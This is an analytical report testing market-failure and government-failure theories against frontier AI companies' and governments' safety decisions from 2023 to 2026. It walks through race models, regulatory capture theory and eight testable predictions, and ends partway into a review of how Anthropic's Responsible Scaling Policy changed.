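# Market failure or government failure: testing two predictions about frontier AI against what companies and governments did, 2023–2026

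## The two theories and what a fair test of them requires

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. About a dozen companies that build such systems have published safety policies that name dangers such as help with biological weapons, attacks on computer networks and AI that speeds up AI research. Two bodies of economic theory yield predictions about who will mishandle these risks. According to the theory of market failure, competing companies will supply too little safety because other people bear most of the harm and rivals gain from any delay. According to the theory of government failure, public control of a risk can also go wrong, because officials respond to votes, lobbying, budgets and power. The first record for testing these predictions on frontier AI comes from 2023 to 2026, when companies wrote and rewrote safety policies while governments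 issued and revoked rules.

In *A Theory of "Non-Market Failure"* (1978), Charles Wolf, an economist at the American policy research institute RAND, traced both market failure and government failure to a gap between how much a decision benefits or harms the people who make it and how much it benefits or harms society. Company managers and public officials both follow their incentives, which can lead either group to make decisions that are bad for society.

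### Market failure

Economists call an outcome efficient when no change could make one person better off without making someone else worse off. *Government Failure versus Market Failure* (Winston 2006) defines a market failure as a market outcome that is inefficient in this sense. Four causes of market failure matter for AI.

The first kind of market failure in most textbooks is harm to outsiders, called an externality. Wolf's everyday example is aircraft noise. People under a flight path have no market in which to charge the airline for their lost sleep, so it flies more, and louder, than it would if it had to pay them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, gives a similar example from AI. When someone uses a system to make sexual images of a person without their consent, the victim suffers a harm that never appears in the developer's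 accounts.

Safety knowledge is also a public good, meaning that people benefit from it whether or not they paid. According to Wolf, production of an ordinary good with side benefits is efficient when the cost of one more unit equals its value to the buyer plus the sum of its values to everyone else. For a pure public good, the buyer's separate value drops to zero and only the sum is left. A company, however, weighs the cost against the value to itself. In an invented example, a new test for dangerous capabilities costs $10 million to develop. It is worth $4 million to the company that develops it, $2 million to each of five rivals that can copy it, and $25 million to the public. The total benefit is $39 million, yet the company loses $6 million by developing the test. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) describes the benefits of preparing for AI accidents as widely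 spread, and the costs as falling on whoever slows down or pays for standby capacity.

Hidden information makes the shortfall harder to correct. Developers know what data they used, what safety problems came up in training and how a model performed on internal tests, but the *International AI Safety Report* notes that much of this stays private. If customers and insurers cannot tell which companies are careful, they cannot reward those companies for it.

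The last cause is racing. A company that holds back a model for more testing may lose customers to one that does not. Economists have modeled this mechanism formally. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, adds that the heads of the leading companies describe the prize in existential terms. If they believe the winner will decide humanity's future, they will give up a great deal for a lead of a few months, whether or not they are right.

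All four causes can affect a single decision. Suppose a company has a model ready in March but could spend two more months checking whether the model helps a novice make a pathogen. Most of the people the pathogen would kill are not the company's customers. Any test method the company invents will help its rivals. No outsider could tell whether it had done the checks well, and a competitor may launch in April.

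The theory allows for companies investing in some kinds of safety, as its critics rightly point out. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, grant that developers have strong reasons to avoid a catastrophe that would ruin their reputations and provoke a regulatory crackdown. Trout goes further, arguing that competition improves safety when the faults are everyday ones. Chatbots that invent facts annoy paying customers, so a company that fixes the problem wins business. A formula from Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, helps show the limits of this market discipline. They write the value of an AI investment to a firm as E(X) − λσ(X), the expected return minus a penalty for how much the return varies, where λ is the firm's aversion to risk. Nervous buyers and insurers make that penalty matter to the firm. But X is the firm's own return, so it includes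 harm to strangers only if a court or regulator makes the firm pay for it.

So the useful form of the market-failure theory predicts that companies will spend freely to prevent frequent faults that customers notice, but too little to prevent rare disasters that fall on others. This is narrower than the claim that companies cut corners. As evidence that they neglect rare disasters, Trout cites press stories of leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. These stories are suggestive but selective, since the press doesn't report tests that companies ran properly. Trout also works for an AI insurance company, which could profit from insuring against the risks that companies neglect, though it did not fund the paper.

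### Government failure

Winston defines government failure as intervening in a market that was working, or correcting a real market failure less efficiently than the government could have. For a new danger, the definition also has to cover inaction, because a government that could have cheaply reduced a serious risk but did nothing has also missed an improvement it could have made.

The oldest explanation is that concentrated interests beat diffuse ones. One example is milk price supports, which Winston's introduction lists among the counterproductive price regulations of the past. Each dairy farmer gains enough from a higher price to pay for a lobbyist, but households lose too little per carton to protest. The economist George Stigler built a general theory on this asymmetry in 1971. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes his claim that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry".

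Regulatory capture is the bending of public rules towards the interests of the firms they govern. It can loosen the rules or tighten them in ways that shut out smaller rivals, and it does not require bribes. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) lists the usual channels as the industry's greater expertise, the movement of staff between agencies and firms, and the power to decide what gets discussed.

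Wolf also argued that politicians discount the future more steeply than society does, because they earn credit for publicising a problem and passing a law but seldom answer for carrying the law out. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of public preferences in seven countries, finds a mismatch between short-term incentives to promote innovation and the public's longer-term worry about risk. This fits Wolf's account, but opinion data cannot show that election timetables produced the mismatch.

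Officials may also not know enough. In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman write that companies hold the knowledge a regulator needs to turn "make AI safe" into a workable requirement, a problem they call the technical deficit. Major legislation also takes years, while the best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month.

Finally, officials may use public power for their own ends. Wolf called an agency's private goals "internalities", by analogy with externalities. His example was the American postal service, which set postmasters' pay by how many employees, branch offices and trucks they had, so a postmaster who saved money reduced his own salary. The government-failure lens extends the idea from padding a budget to using a safety power to favour an ally or punish a critic.

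In a hypothetical AI case, a legislature wants to license large models. Three companies stand to gain or lose heavily, and their specialists attend every hearing. Millions of people would each face a slightly lower risk of disaster, but none of them attends. The committee's staff have never trained a model, so they borrow the companies' definitions. Its members face voters in two years and the danger may be ten years away, so they care more about announcing the law than about how well it is enforced. Once licences are required, a minister can withhold one from a company that has opposed him.

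How often capture happens is much less certain than how it would work. Carpenter and Moss argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that observers very often misdiagnose it, and they dispute one of the most quoted pieces of evidence for it. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission, predicting that such a commission would increasingly share the railroads' views as it aged. Scholars have cited his letter ever since as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss point out that it records a forecast by one man with an interest in the matter and contains no evidence of what the commission later did.

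### Four possible outcomes

The market-failure theory is mainly about firms and the government-failure theory is mainly about governments, so each can be right or wrong regardless of the other. People are therefore mistaken when they argue, as they often do, that a careless company makes the case for regulation or that a bungled regulation makes the case for leaving companies alone.

| | Governments manage the risk well | Governments mismanage the risk |
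|---|---|---|
| **Companies supply enough safety** | Neither fails: companies pay for costly precautions unprompted, and public rules are light or well aimed | Only governments fail: careful companies face rules that waste effort, protect incumbents or punish critics |
| **Companies supply too little safety** | Only firms fail: companies cut corners, and competent rules make up the shortfall | Both fail: companies cut corners, and officials look away, act too late or use their powers for other ends |

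Proof that companies cut corners would rule out the top row but leave the choice of column open. Wolf made the same point about policy in general. He argued that an inadequate market is necessary to justify government intervention but not sufficient, because the remedy may be worse. He thought it was impossible to determine in general which failure is larger. Winston, with almost thirty more years of studies, concluded that government failure may cost considerably more. However, his evidence comes from American policies such as antitrust, economic regulation and the public financing of services, so it is of little use for judging rare disasters from a new technology.

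The two failures can also reinforce each other. Developers' private knowledge keeps customers from judging them and makes regulators depend on them. Hadfield and Freedman warn that voluntary self-regulation can reduce political support for binding rules, so a weak company promise may help to produce a weak law. Governments also compete with each other. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that a country may hesitate to adopt safeguards that slow its own developers if it thinks others will not follow. The bottom right cell, where both failures occur, is therefore more than a coincidence, and a test has to allow for it.

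### What a prediction has to do

Both theories are too easy to confirm. Capture can explain why a government loosens a rule on AI, since companies dislike burdens, and also why it tightens one, since large incumbents can afford compliance and small rivals cannot. It can even explain why a rule stays the same. When American textile makers stopped asking for changes to a workplace standard on cotton dust, the economist Kip Viscusi took their silence as a sign that the standard now protected them from newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that a rule may last because of inertia, because American institutions make change difficult, or because the public likes it. The market-failure theory can also be made to fit opposite outcomes, if a company that weakens its safety policy is said to be racing its competitors and one that strengthens it is said to be advertising.

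Karl Popper considered this kind of elasticity the mark of a pseudoscience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) explains his view that a theory counts as scientific by making predictions that could turn out false. A fair test of the two theories therefore requires stating beforehand what observation would count against each. "Capture will shape the rules" is too vague for this. A testable version is "The final rule will drop the clauses that the largest companies opposed and keep the ones they asked for."

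The date of a prediction also matters, though philosophers disagree about why. The encyclopedia describes a thought experiment by Patrick Maher. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and predicts heads for the hundredth. Another predicts all 100 results before the first toss and is right about the first 99. Both predict heads for the last toss, but almost anyone would rather bet with the second person, who seems to have a method. John Stuart Mill thought such successes impressed only "the ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes held that timing itself adds nothing, but that a hypothesis proposed in advance is usually stronger because its author had independent grounds for it.

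In practice, both camps in this dispute could accept two kinds of prediction as tests against the record of 2023 to 2026. The first is a forecast published before the event. The second is a consequence of a model published before the event, because economists had other grounds for the model and could not have built it to fit. The second kind is weaker, since whoever derives the consequences in 2026 already knows the result and may pick the ones that match it. *Prediction versus Accommodation in Economics* gives some reason to be strict about this, arguing that economists who are not committed to orthodox theory should often demand real forecasts and not settle for a good fit to the past.

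A prediction must also distinguish between the two theories. On one account in the encyclopedia, a successful prediction counts as novel only if the best available rival theory does not also imply it. Mercury's orbit favoured Einstein's theory because it did not follow straightforwardly from Newton's mechanics. The prediction that AI companies will lobby against expensive rules fails this requirement, because it follows from both theories and from common sense.

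### The rival explanations

Three explanations besides the two theories can account for much of what companies and governments do about AI, and each leaves different evidence.

Policy learning means changing a rule because experience has shown a better one. Winston, who is generally critical of government, reports isolated cases in which officials learned from research, and he counts deregulation and well-designed emissions trading among the reforms that worked. Companies can learn too. The *International AI Safety Report* finds that current methods don't reliably assess what models can do, so a company that drops a test from its safety policy may have learned that the test didn't work. If learning is the cause, the revision should come with evidence, keep the old aim and sometimes be to the reviser's disadvantage, so a series of revisions that all save money looks less like learning.

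Many policy reversals result from a change of party in office, without any industry's influence. New American presidents can easily revoke their predecessors' executive orders. In *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, Thrower (2017) studied all the orders revoked between 1937 and 2013 and found support for a theory that the political climate helps determine how long an order lasts. The ban on American aid to foreign organisations that provide abortions has been lifted or restored at every change of party since 1993. If party is the cause, reversals should come early in the new administration, cover many unrelated subjects and follow the winner's platform even where companies wanted something else.

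New information about risk differs from policy learning because it is about how dangerous the technology is, not how well a rule works. If tests show that models are more dangerous than experts believed, safeguards should tighten at several companies and in several countries at about the same time, whatever their commercial or political position. If the results are reassuring, safeguards should loosen just as widely. New information about risk does not explain why a company would relax its safeguards while its own tests show rising danger.

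### A worked example

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favors one explanation over another. It is the probability of the observation if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Multiplying someone's prior odds on the first explanation by this ratio gives the odds they should assign it after the observation.

Suppose a government orders AI companies to report their safety tests. The opposition then wins an election and revokes the order within months. One explanation is capture, meaning that companies that disliked the order steered the new government. The other is party alone, meaning that the new government would have cancelled its predecessor's order even if AI companies had said nothing. The numbers in the table are all invented, and they start from a 50 per cent probability that capture is the explanation.

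| Observation | Probability if capture | Probability if party alone | Likelihood ratio | Belief in capture afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The new government revokes the order | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.2 | 55% |
| The replacement follows the companies' requests where the party's platform pointed the other way | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6 | 86% |
| The replacement does not follow them there | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 31% |

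The revocation is the dramatic event, and it moves belief by five percentage points. Capture made it likely, but so did the election. The dull details of the replacement do far more, in either direction. Someone who saw the revocation and then the companies' requests in the new text would multiply 1.2 by 6 and arrive at 88 per cent; with the requests missing, the same person would end at 35 per cent. (Multiplying like this assumes that, under each explanation, the first observation does not change the chance of the second.)

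Forgetting the election can easily lead to the wrong answer. Suppose that an uncaptured government that has not changed hands would revoke such an order with a probability of only 0.10. The same revocation then has a ratio of 9 and raises belief in capture to 90 per cent, because capture is being compared with a different rival explanation. Much of the argument about real revocations depends on the figure in the "party alone" column, and the best guide to that figure is how often new governments cancel comparable orders on subjects in which AI companies have no stake.

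### Few companies, one dominant government, three years

Even well-chosen predictions can be tested against only a few independent cases. The *International AI Safety Report* tabulates the safety frameworks of twelve developers and finds that they cover similar risks. Companies read one another's policies, hire one another's staff and answer to the same critics, so the twelve documents provide much less evidence than twelve independent trials would. Suppose a theory implies that four companies will each weaken a promise, while a rival explanation gives each of them an even chance of doing so. If all four weaken it, the likelihood ratio in the theory's favor is 16 if they decided separately, but only 2 if three of them merely copied the leader.

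There are even fewer governments to compare. The *International AI Safety Report* attributes 64.5 per cent of the notable AI models of 2024 to the United States and 24.2 per cent to China, so the US government's decisions outweigh most other public decisions on frontier AI. The American presidency changed party only once between 2023 and 2026, in January 2025. Other things changed at the same time, including the technology and the companies' wealth, and no statistical method can separate the effects of causes that changed together only once. Comparisons with other countries and with American states help, though none of them governs an AI industry of the same size.

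Three years is also too short to test some of the theory. Olney expected the railroad commission to side more with the railroads as it aged, and a claim that an agency will drift slowly can't be refuted while the agency is new. Disasters are rare, so a few years without one could mean that companies were careful, or that they were careless and lucky. Nobody knows how much safety would be efficient, so nobody can directly measure how far companies fall short of it. Wolf conceded that even the theory of market failure, the better developed of the two, predicts the direction of effects but rarely their size. The record can therefore test only whether companies and officials moved in the direction their incentives pointed, and whether they did so even when learning, elections and new evidence pointed elsewhere.

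## From economic models to eight testable predictions

Predicting what companies and officials will do requires an account of what motivates them. For companies, the oldest formal account for AI is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published a decade before the 2023–2026 record begins. *Racing to the Precipice* describes several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI, each of which can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

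### A race between two teams

Their model has n teams. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so every precaution slows it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. Only the winner's safety level affects the outcome. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

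A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, no matter which team causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. µ measures how much skill matters compared with corner-cutting. Dropping all precautions adds at most 1 to a team's score, so recklessness seldom changes the winner when µ is 10 but nearly always does when µ is close to 0.

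Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own. Suppose there are two teams, with e = 1 and µ = 1.5, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team then lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/µ, or about 0.0067. A win is worth 1 and a loss 0, so its expected payoff rises by the same amount. The cut also adds a 0.01 chance of disaster to the half of races the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005, so the team still gains overall.

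The rival makes the same calculation, so both teams keep cutting safety. As safety falls, a win is worth less, and the gain from each further cut shrinks until it equals the loss at s = 0.75 (0.0067 × 0.75 = 0.005). Each team still wins half the time, but the chance of disaster has risen from zero to 25 per cent and each team's expected payoff has fallen to 0.375.

Adding teams makes this worse, because a team that will probably lose has little reason to make its AI safe. With five teams, trimming safety still adds 0.0067 to a team's chance of winning. But each team now wins only one race in five, so the extra danger reduces its expected payoff by 0.002 instead of 0.005. A team therefore gains by trimming until safety has fallen to 0.3 and the chance of disaster has reached 70 per cent.

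More surprisingly, giving the teams more information also raises the risk of disaster. If each of the two teams learns its own capability but not its rival's, then in equilibrium each sets its safety at half its capability. The strongest possible team, at 1.5, picks the same 0.75 that every team picked when it knew neither capability. Any weaker team picks less, because it is unlikely to win without taking more risk. The chance of disaster doubles to 50 per cent. If all capabilities are public, the leader sets its safety equal to its lead. A leader at 1.2 with a rival at 0.9 chooses 0.3, because if it chose any more, the rival could overtake it by dropping all precautions. Averaged over all possible pairs of teams, the chance of disaster is then 52 per cent.

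The formulas in the paper give these results for µ = 1.5:

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

Halving the enmity removes the danger in one case and reduces it in the others. It also makes full openness slightly safer than private knowledge, so the model does not show that secrecy is generally safer.

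The formulas also show how much a single careful team can reduce the risk. In the two-team race without information, if one team returns to complete safety while the other stays at 0.75, the careful team wins 35 per cent of the time. Its expected payoff falls only from 0.375 to 0.347, and the chance of disaster falls from 25 to 16 per cent. Managers with even a mild concern for the public might accept that loss. In the five-team race, a team that does the same wins less than 1 per cent of the time and loses about 86 per cent of its expected payoff, while the chance of disaster falls only from 70 to 69 per cent.

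Adding teams can even make the race safer if the model instead assumes that each team knows its own capability and that skill matters far more than cutting corners. Only weak teams then gamble, and the more teams there are, the less likely it is that a weak one wins. At µ = 10 and full enmity, the chance of disaster is 1.3 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five. Anyone who cites this model to predict that companies will be careless is therefore assuming that skipping precautions gives a company a real lead, and whether it does in frontier AI is an empirical question. The model also covers only a single race with one finish and one prize, and leaves out customers, courts and regulators.

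### Racing towards a bad bet

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), a newer paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn of the University of Chicago and Vanderbilt University, models money instead of capability. Firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. In this model too, more competitors raise the risk that AGI ends in catastrophe, because when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes into speed.

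In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. When there are few, more resources can also make AGI safer, because each firm can invest in both speed and precautions. Above a critical number of firms, more resources make it less safe. Taxing or limiting computing power could therefore reduce the danger in a race among many companies but increase it in a race between two or three.

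Past that critical size, firms also keep racing even though the expected payoff from reaching AGI has become negative. They do so because a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, as Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose AGI is worth 20 to the firm that builds it, every firm loses 100 in a catastrophe, and the first firm to reach AGI has a 25 per cent chance of causing one. Winning is then worth 0.75 × 20 − 0.25 × 100, which is −10. A firm that stands aside while a rival wins gets −25. Each firm therefore races, although every firm would be better off if none did.

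*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the decision to deploy AGI as a question of timing and reaches a similar result. In its model, competitors always deploy earlier than a planner acting in everyone's interest would. But it finds that private liability, if well designed, can deter unsafe deployment even when the risk is existential. The forecast of a reckless race therefore applies to firms that do not expect to pay for the damage they cause.

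These two papers can help explain the record, but they hardly count as predictions of it. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the Chicago model's authors work, announced that paper on 22 June 2026, after most of the events had happened. The predictions about companies below therefore rely on the work from 2013 and 2019.

### When companies can cooperate

In the two-team example, both teams would have been better off at complete safety. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) sets out when they might agree to stay there. All three researchers worked at the time for OpenAI, one of the companies this report covers.

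In their analysis a company can cooperate, by keeping its investment in safety at an acceptable level, or defect. Write A for its payoff if both companies cooperate, B if it cooperates alone, C if it defects alone and D if both defect. If it thinks the other company will cooperate with probability p, it does better to cooperate when

pA + (1 − p)B > pC + (1 − p)D.

Suppose A is 10, B is 0, C is 7 and D is 4 (the numbers are invented). The company should cooperate if it is at least 57 per cent sure that its rival will. If some arrangement reduces the loss from being the only careful company, so that B rises to 2, the threshold falls to 40 per cent. If the gain from defecting while the rival cooperates increases, so that C is 12, the company should defect even if it is certain that its rival will cooperate.

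Their five conditions for cooperation follow from the inequality: trust in the other side, a large gain from joint care, a small loss from being careful alone, a small gain from being careless alone, and a large loss if everyone is careless. Most of their suggestions for making cooperation more likely are modest, such as correcting false beliefs about rivals, doing research together, letting outsiders inspect more of the work, and attaching rewards or penalties to safety standards.

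They also ask why drug companies, which care a great deal about getting to market first, do not race to the bottom on safety. They answer that regulation, liability, self-regulation and customers have made failures expensive enough to raise the minimum level of safety. Self-regulation by itself has a mixed record. American nuclear operators run a scheme of mutual inspection that most observers rate above the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, possibly because the nuclear scheme is backed by a government regulator that can impose sanctions.

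Askell and colleagues acknowledge that the race may not happen. Being first is often worth less than people expect, since latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. AI development may also have no endpoint, and companies that interact repeatedly can punish a cheat in the next round, which makes cooperation easier. A sudden leap in capability would remove the chance to punish cheating later. Askell and colleagues describe their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios, in which being first carries at least a moderate advantage.

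In this record, only precautions that slow a company relative to its rivals are informative tests. The race models and common sense would both lead us to expect a company to keep a promise that is easy to keep, or to fix a fault for which courts would make it pay.

### How an industry gets the rule it wants

If liability and regulation can raise minimum standards, the next problem is who writes the rules. Even an impartial regulator would struggle with limited knowledge and slow procedures, and Askell and colleagues add that companies can move abroad. Stigler (1971) worried instead about whose side the regulator would take.

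Carrigan and Coglianese summarize Stigler's argument in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. The state can force people to pay taxes and obey rules, which even the richest company cannot do. An industry would like to use that power for its own benefit. It may want subsidies, control over who enters the market, fixed prices, or rules that hamper substitutes for its product or help goods that people buy alongside it. Politicians can supply these, and companies can give politicians the money, jobs for party members and election help they need. The voters who bear the cost, like the households that overpay for milk, are unlikely to protest.

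Stigler thought firms would usually prefer barriers to entry over subsidies, even though subsidies look like the best of the four for an industry, because newcomers can enter and share a subsidy. A university that lobbies for more research funding, for example, may lose the money to other universities. A rule can be a barrier to entry without looking like one. A grandfather clause exempts existing firms from a new requirement, so the requirement raises costs only for firms that enter later.

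Stigler's evidence was weak. He found that in the 1930s, American states set stricter limits on lorries where railway freight hauls were short. Because lorries competed best on short routes, he inferred that railways were using the law against a competitor. Carrigan and Coglianese report another explanation, that states with long hauls are sparsely populated, so heavy lorries endanger fewer people there. Within a decade of the article, the federal government had begun to deregulate airlines, trucking and telecommunications, removing barriers the theory predicted incumbents would keep. Congress had also passed environmental laws that industry fought.

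A later version by the economist Sam Peltzman fits such cases better. In his model, the regulator wants support from every group that cares about a rule, so it gives the industry part of what it asks for. This version is more useful for AI because it predicts that the industry will win concessions in the details of a law more often than it will get everything it wants.

Stigler's argument depends on companies organising while the public does not, and Mancur Olson had already explained why this happens. *Collective action* (2008) starts from the point that everyone in a group benefits from a favourable law whether or not they helped to get it. A firm that pays for lobbying receives half the benefit if its industry has two equal firms and a tenth if it has ten, while one person in a group of a million receives a millionth. Suppose a campaign costs $2 million and wins a rule worth $10 million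 to the industry. Either of two firms would pay for it alone. None of ten firms would, because each gains only $1 million, but they can meet and split the bill. A million people cannot, even if the rule costs each of them $30 and their total loss is three times the industry's gain.

Large groups sometimes organise, but they usually need what Olson calls selective incentives, which reward or punish individual members. Unions make membership a condition of the job, and some farm lobbies collect their dues from rebates paid by farm cooperatives. People who might die in an AI disaster have no such incentives. Olson observed that even consumers, who have an obvious shared interest in lower prices, are mostly unorganised in every major country.

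Olson's logic raises a difficulty for the market-failure theory. If a dozen AI developers are few enough to lobby together, they should also be few enough to agree on safety. His earlier book, *The Logic of Collective Action*, suggests why lobbying may be easier. A firm that doesn't help lobby for a tax cut takes nothing away from the others, so they can go ahead without it. But when firms restrict output to keep prices up, a single firm that refuses can expand and take the whole gain, so nearly all of them must take part. An agreement to slow down AI development resembles the price agreement, because one developer that kept going could take the customers of all the others.

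The economist Bruce Yandle also considered people who want a rule for good reasons. His article *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), in the policy magazine *Regulation*, describes American laws that closed bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because their legal competitors had to shut for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the laws, so the bootleggers could lobby in private. Regulators also liked the laws because they were easy to administer.

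The two allies are most likely to disagree about the form of a rule. In a retrospective for the Cato Institute, Yandle noted that firms already using a particular technology, especially those with a patent on it, have little reason to support standards that reward whoever gets the best result at the lowest cost. They prefer uniform federal rules to the ordinary courts, because judges are unpredictable and sometimes shut a polluter down. For AI, this suggests that large developers will be comfortable with a law that requires the tests they already run, but much less comfortable with the liability that the race models support.

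Whether capture loosens or tightens a rule should depend on who can best bear the cost. An industry that expects a rule to cost it more than it costs outsiders will try to loosen it, while one that can comply more easily than newcomers may want it strict. Companies can also have an innocent reason to ask for regulation. Bueno de Mesquita suggested to UChicago News that firms may support common rules because these relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety in order to keep up. A company's public support for a law is therefore poor evidence of its motives. Whether it still supports the clauses that would cost it most is better evidence.

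### Four predictions about companies

The race models and the conditions for cooperation yield four predictions that the events of 2023 to 2026 could have contradicted.

1. Companies will loosen their safety commitments when these start to bind. A safety framework, which sets out what a company will do if a model has dangerous capabilities, costs little while the models are harmless, and it earns some goodwill. When a model approaches a danger threshold, the promise begins to cost time, and that is when trimming pays. The cuts should fall on expensive clauses, above all on any pause commitment, which is a promise to stop training or deploying models if the required safeguards are not ready. They should also come close to the moment when a model would trigger those clauses. The prediction fails if companies reach their own thresholds without the safeguards and hold their models back under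 the original wording. It also does badly if they cut cheap clauses as often as expensive ones.

2. Loosening will follow rivals' moves and cite them. Armstrong and colleagues picture teams lowering their precautions a little at a time in response to one another, and Askell and colleagues describe distrust spreading in the same way. Companies should therefore relax their rules soon after a close competitor has relaxed its own or released a model without comparable safeguards. Some should adopt a competitor clause, a provision that allows them to relax in exactly that situation. Citing a rival is weak evidence alone, because rivals make convenient excuses. The order of events is weak evidence too, because companies copying a better policy would also move one after another. It would count against the prediction if companies kept or tightened their safeguards after a rival's retreat, or if the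 company with the longest lead, which can best afford to be careful, retreated first.

3. Structures that limit profit will give way as capital needs grow. This takes a step beyond the race models, which contain no investors. If speed depends on computing power that costs billions, a company that caps its investors' returns, or lets a nonprofit board overrule them, will raise less money than its rivals and fall behind. Investors should then ask for the limits to go, and the change should come with a large round of funding. A company that kept a strict limit through several rounds as large as its competitors' would be a clear counterexample. If a company dropped its limits when it had no need of money, that would be a mark against this mechanism, and plain greed would explain the change better.

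4. Costly restraint will be rare and short. Restraint is costly if a company has a model it could sell, or a training run it could start, and waits while a close rival carries on. The two-team race gives only faint support for this prediction, since restraint was cheap there and did some good. The five-team race gives strong support. A delay shorter than the company's lead tells us little, because the company gives up no ground. The telling counterexample would be a company that waited long enough for a rival to overtake it and then kept waiting, or several companies that did so at different times. A joint slowdown would also contradict the prediction, but it need not contradict the theory behind it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down when one firm can credibly bind itself to do so.

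### Four predictions about governments

The government-failure theory is harder to specify because it isn't based on a single model and officials have more kinds of motive than firms in a race do. Each prediction therefore needs a comparison that distinguishes self-interested officials from those who are merely cautious or lack information.

5. Rules will bend towards the firms they govern. The way to check is to collect what the largest developers asked for before a decision and compare it, clause by clause, with the final text. If Peltzman is right they should get part of what they wanted, and where large and small developers disagree, the large ones should usually win. Yandle's account adds that they should seek uniform national rules and resist liability. But companies sometimes ask for sensible things, so the best evidence comes from clauses on which independent experts advised the opposite.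 The prediction fails if legislatures pass binding rules with the costly clauses intact over the united opposition of the largest developers, or refuse them protections against newcomers that they openly sought.

6. Policy will follow elections and visible incidents more than risk. Voters have little reason to study AI, so they notice it when something goes wrong in public or when a candidate makes it an issue, and politicians respond to what voters notice. Major changes should cluster after elections and headlines, and alarming test results that nobody reports should change little. Incidents complicate the test because they carry real information about risk. The fairest comparison is between a publicised accident and an obscure technical finding of similar gravity. A government that tightened its rules on the strength of such a finding, with no scandal and no election near, would count against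 the prediction, as would a new government that kept its opponents' AI rules because the danger had not changed.

7. Agencies that oversee AI will lack staff, independence and public output. Everyone benefits a little from an agency that tests AI models well, so by Olson's reasoning hardly anyone will fight for its budget. The companies it examines have money, specialists and a strong interest in its conclusions. If it sees their models only with their permission, it also has a motive to keep awkward findings to itself. Every new agency starts small, which makes early weakness poor evidence, and some secrecy protects the public from dangerous details. What matters is whether the weakness lasts. An agency would refute the prediction for its own country if it could hire the experts it needed, examine models by legal right and publish findings that embarrassed a leading company, without its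 budget or its director suffering afterwards.

8. Officials will use safety powers for other ends. The power to coerce that Stigler's industries hoped to borrow is just as useful to the officials who hold it. They may want to reward an ally, punish a critic, win a trade dispute or expand their own department, and safety gives them a reason that is hard to oppose in public, much as the Baptists did for the bootleggers. Bad motives are difficult to prove, so the evidence has to come from unequal treatment: two companies with similar products and similar faults, of which only the one out of favour gets a penalty. If officials act only on documented hazards, and do so against friends of the government as readily as against its critics, the prediction is wrong. It is also wrong if they have such powers and leave them unused in a quarrel where they would have been handy.

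## What changed in company safety frameworks, version by version

The first two predictions about companies are that they will loosen their safety promises once keeping them becomes a burden, and that they will loosen them after their rivals do and blame those rivals. The best evidence on both is the wording of the frameworks, because press coverage tends to pick out a single clause. In February 2026, *Time* accurately reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was dropping the central pledge of its safety policy. But Anthropic also promised to keep the safeguards it already had in operation, and as early as 2024 it had reserved a right to relax them because of a rival.

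### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. It was the first framework of its kind from any company, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. Anthropic defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run the model. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 covered the next, more dangerous kind. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) recalled that it had left ASL-4 and above largely undefined and had hoped to fill them in once it knew more.

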